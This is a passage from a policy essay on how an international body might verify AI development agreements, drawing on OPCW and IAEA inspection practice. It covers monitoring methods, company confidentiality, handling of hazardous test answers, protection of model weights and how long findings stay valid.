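- sensors that measure, for example, how much power a data centre uses;
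- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

The power sensors, a little like seismic stations, measure an outward effect of the activity. Inspectors compare that measurement with the developer's declaration. The intercepting devices would handle much more sensitive data, so both sides would have to vet them. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they say people could probably get round the chip-based and external devices until much more research has been done.

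Whistleblowing and interviews need no new technology. The proposed whistleblowing would be confidential and narrow in scope, so employees would need an official recipient for their evidence. The Douma dispute suggests that this recipient should not report to the managers whose work is in question.

Inspectors can also do some of this work in person. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace techniques that do not yet work. Such access exposes more confidential information, so until the techniques improve, governments will have to choose between accepting that exposure and accepting weaker checks.

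### Where the comparison breaks down

#### Companies hold the secrets

Companies hold most of the secrets in advanced AI. The OPCW offers a precedent for inspecting private companies, since its inspectors already visit private plants on terms that governments negotiate. But an AI company's interests may differ from its government's more than this arrangement allows for. The government might be the company's customer or regulator, or might want its technology for military use, so the company could reasonably ask that its own government see no more of its confidential information than foreign governments do.

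Companies can also make agreements without waiting for a treaty. NPR reports that the heads of six American technology companies signed a document in September 2026 pledging, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. But NPR also reports that evaluators face an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest when they assess these companies. A company that can withdraw its invitation has more control over the process than a state that has ratified an inspection treaty. Contracts could therefore provide the confidentiality rules at first, but the right to inspect would eventually need to be set in law.

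#### The test itself can be dangerous

An AI test can produce hazardous information. The OPCW has experience with such information, since its laboratories identify nerve agents and its files may describe how to make them. An AI body could adopt many of the OPCW's precautions, such as numbered copies, coded names and written authorisation for each reader.

Once the specialists had judged the answers, the secretariat might also destroy most of them, keeping a sealed sample and hashes of the rest in case of a dispute. A hash lets someone confirm that a copy found later matches the original, but nobody can reconstruct the answer from it. A developer could then say that the destroyed answers would have cleared it. The body could reduce this risk by letting the developer's own specialists see the answers before the secretariat destroys them. Giving them access seems acceptable, because the developer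 has the model and could produce similar answers itself.

#### Copying costs nothing

The IAEA and the OPCW keep most of their secrets on computers, so they already face the risk that digital files are easy to copy. During the Douma dispute, for example, Highly Protected OPCW files reached outside professors on a USB drive. AI differs more in how easily a thief can use a stolen file. Someone who steals a centrifuge design still needs specialised materials, a factory and years of work, whereas someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run them, and can pass the weights on to others who have chips.

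The best way to protect a model's weights is for the body never to hold them, which is possible in most cases if it runs tests on the developer's premises or in an enclave. Thieves could still attack the developer directly, and a published finding that a model is dangerous may attract them. The body might therefore check the developer's security as well as its model before announcing a finding. There is no good way to protect weights that have already leaked or that a company has released on purpose.

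#### Findings age quickly

Secrecy is in some respects easier for AI findings than for nuclear ones, because an AI company may replace a model within months, while a reactor may operate for decades. The OPCW's Confidentiality Annex calls for criteria to ensure the "justified durability" of secrecy, although in practice a classification lasts indefinitely unless the supplying state sets an end date. An AI body could keep a model's score secret for six months and then publish it, but keep dangerous answers secret for much longer.

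Procedures are a greater worry, because some of the existing bodies' procedures would take longer than a model stays on the market. But a universal body can act fast when it has to. In 2018 the OPCW published its Salisbury summary 20 days after its experts finished collecting samples. It had approved its laboratories long before the attack. An AI body would need the same preparation, with testers, test questions and secure rooms ready before a developer announced a model.

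Each finding should also carry a date and identify the exact model version tested, preferably by its hash. A reassuring finding needs an expiry date too, because users may later discover better ways to question the model or connect it to new software that lets it do more. The finding would then be wrong even though the model's weights, and therefore its hash, had not changed.
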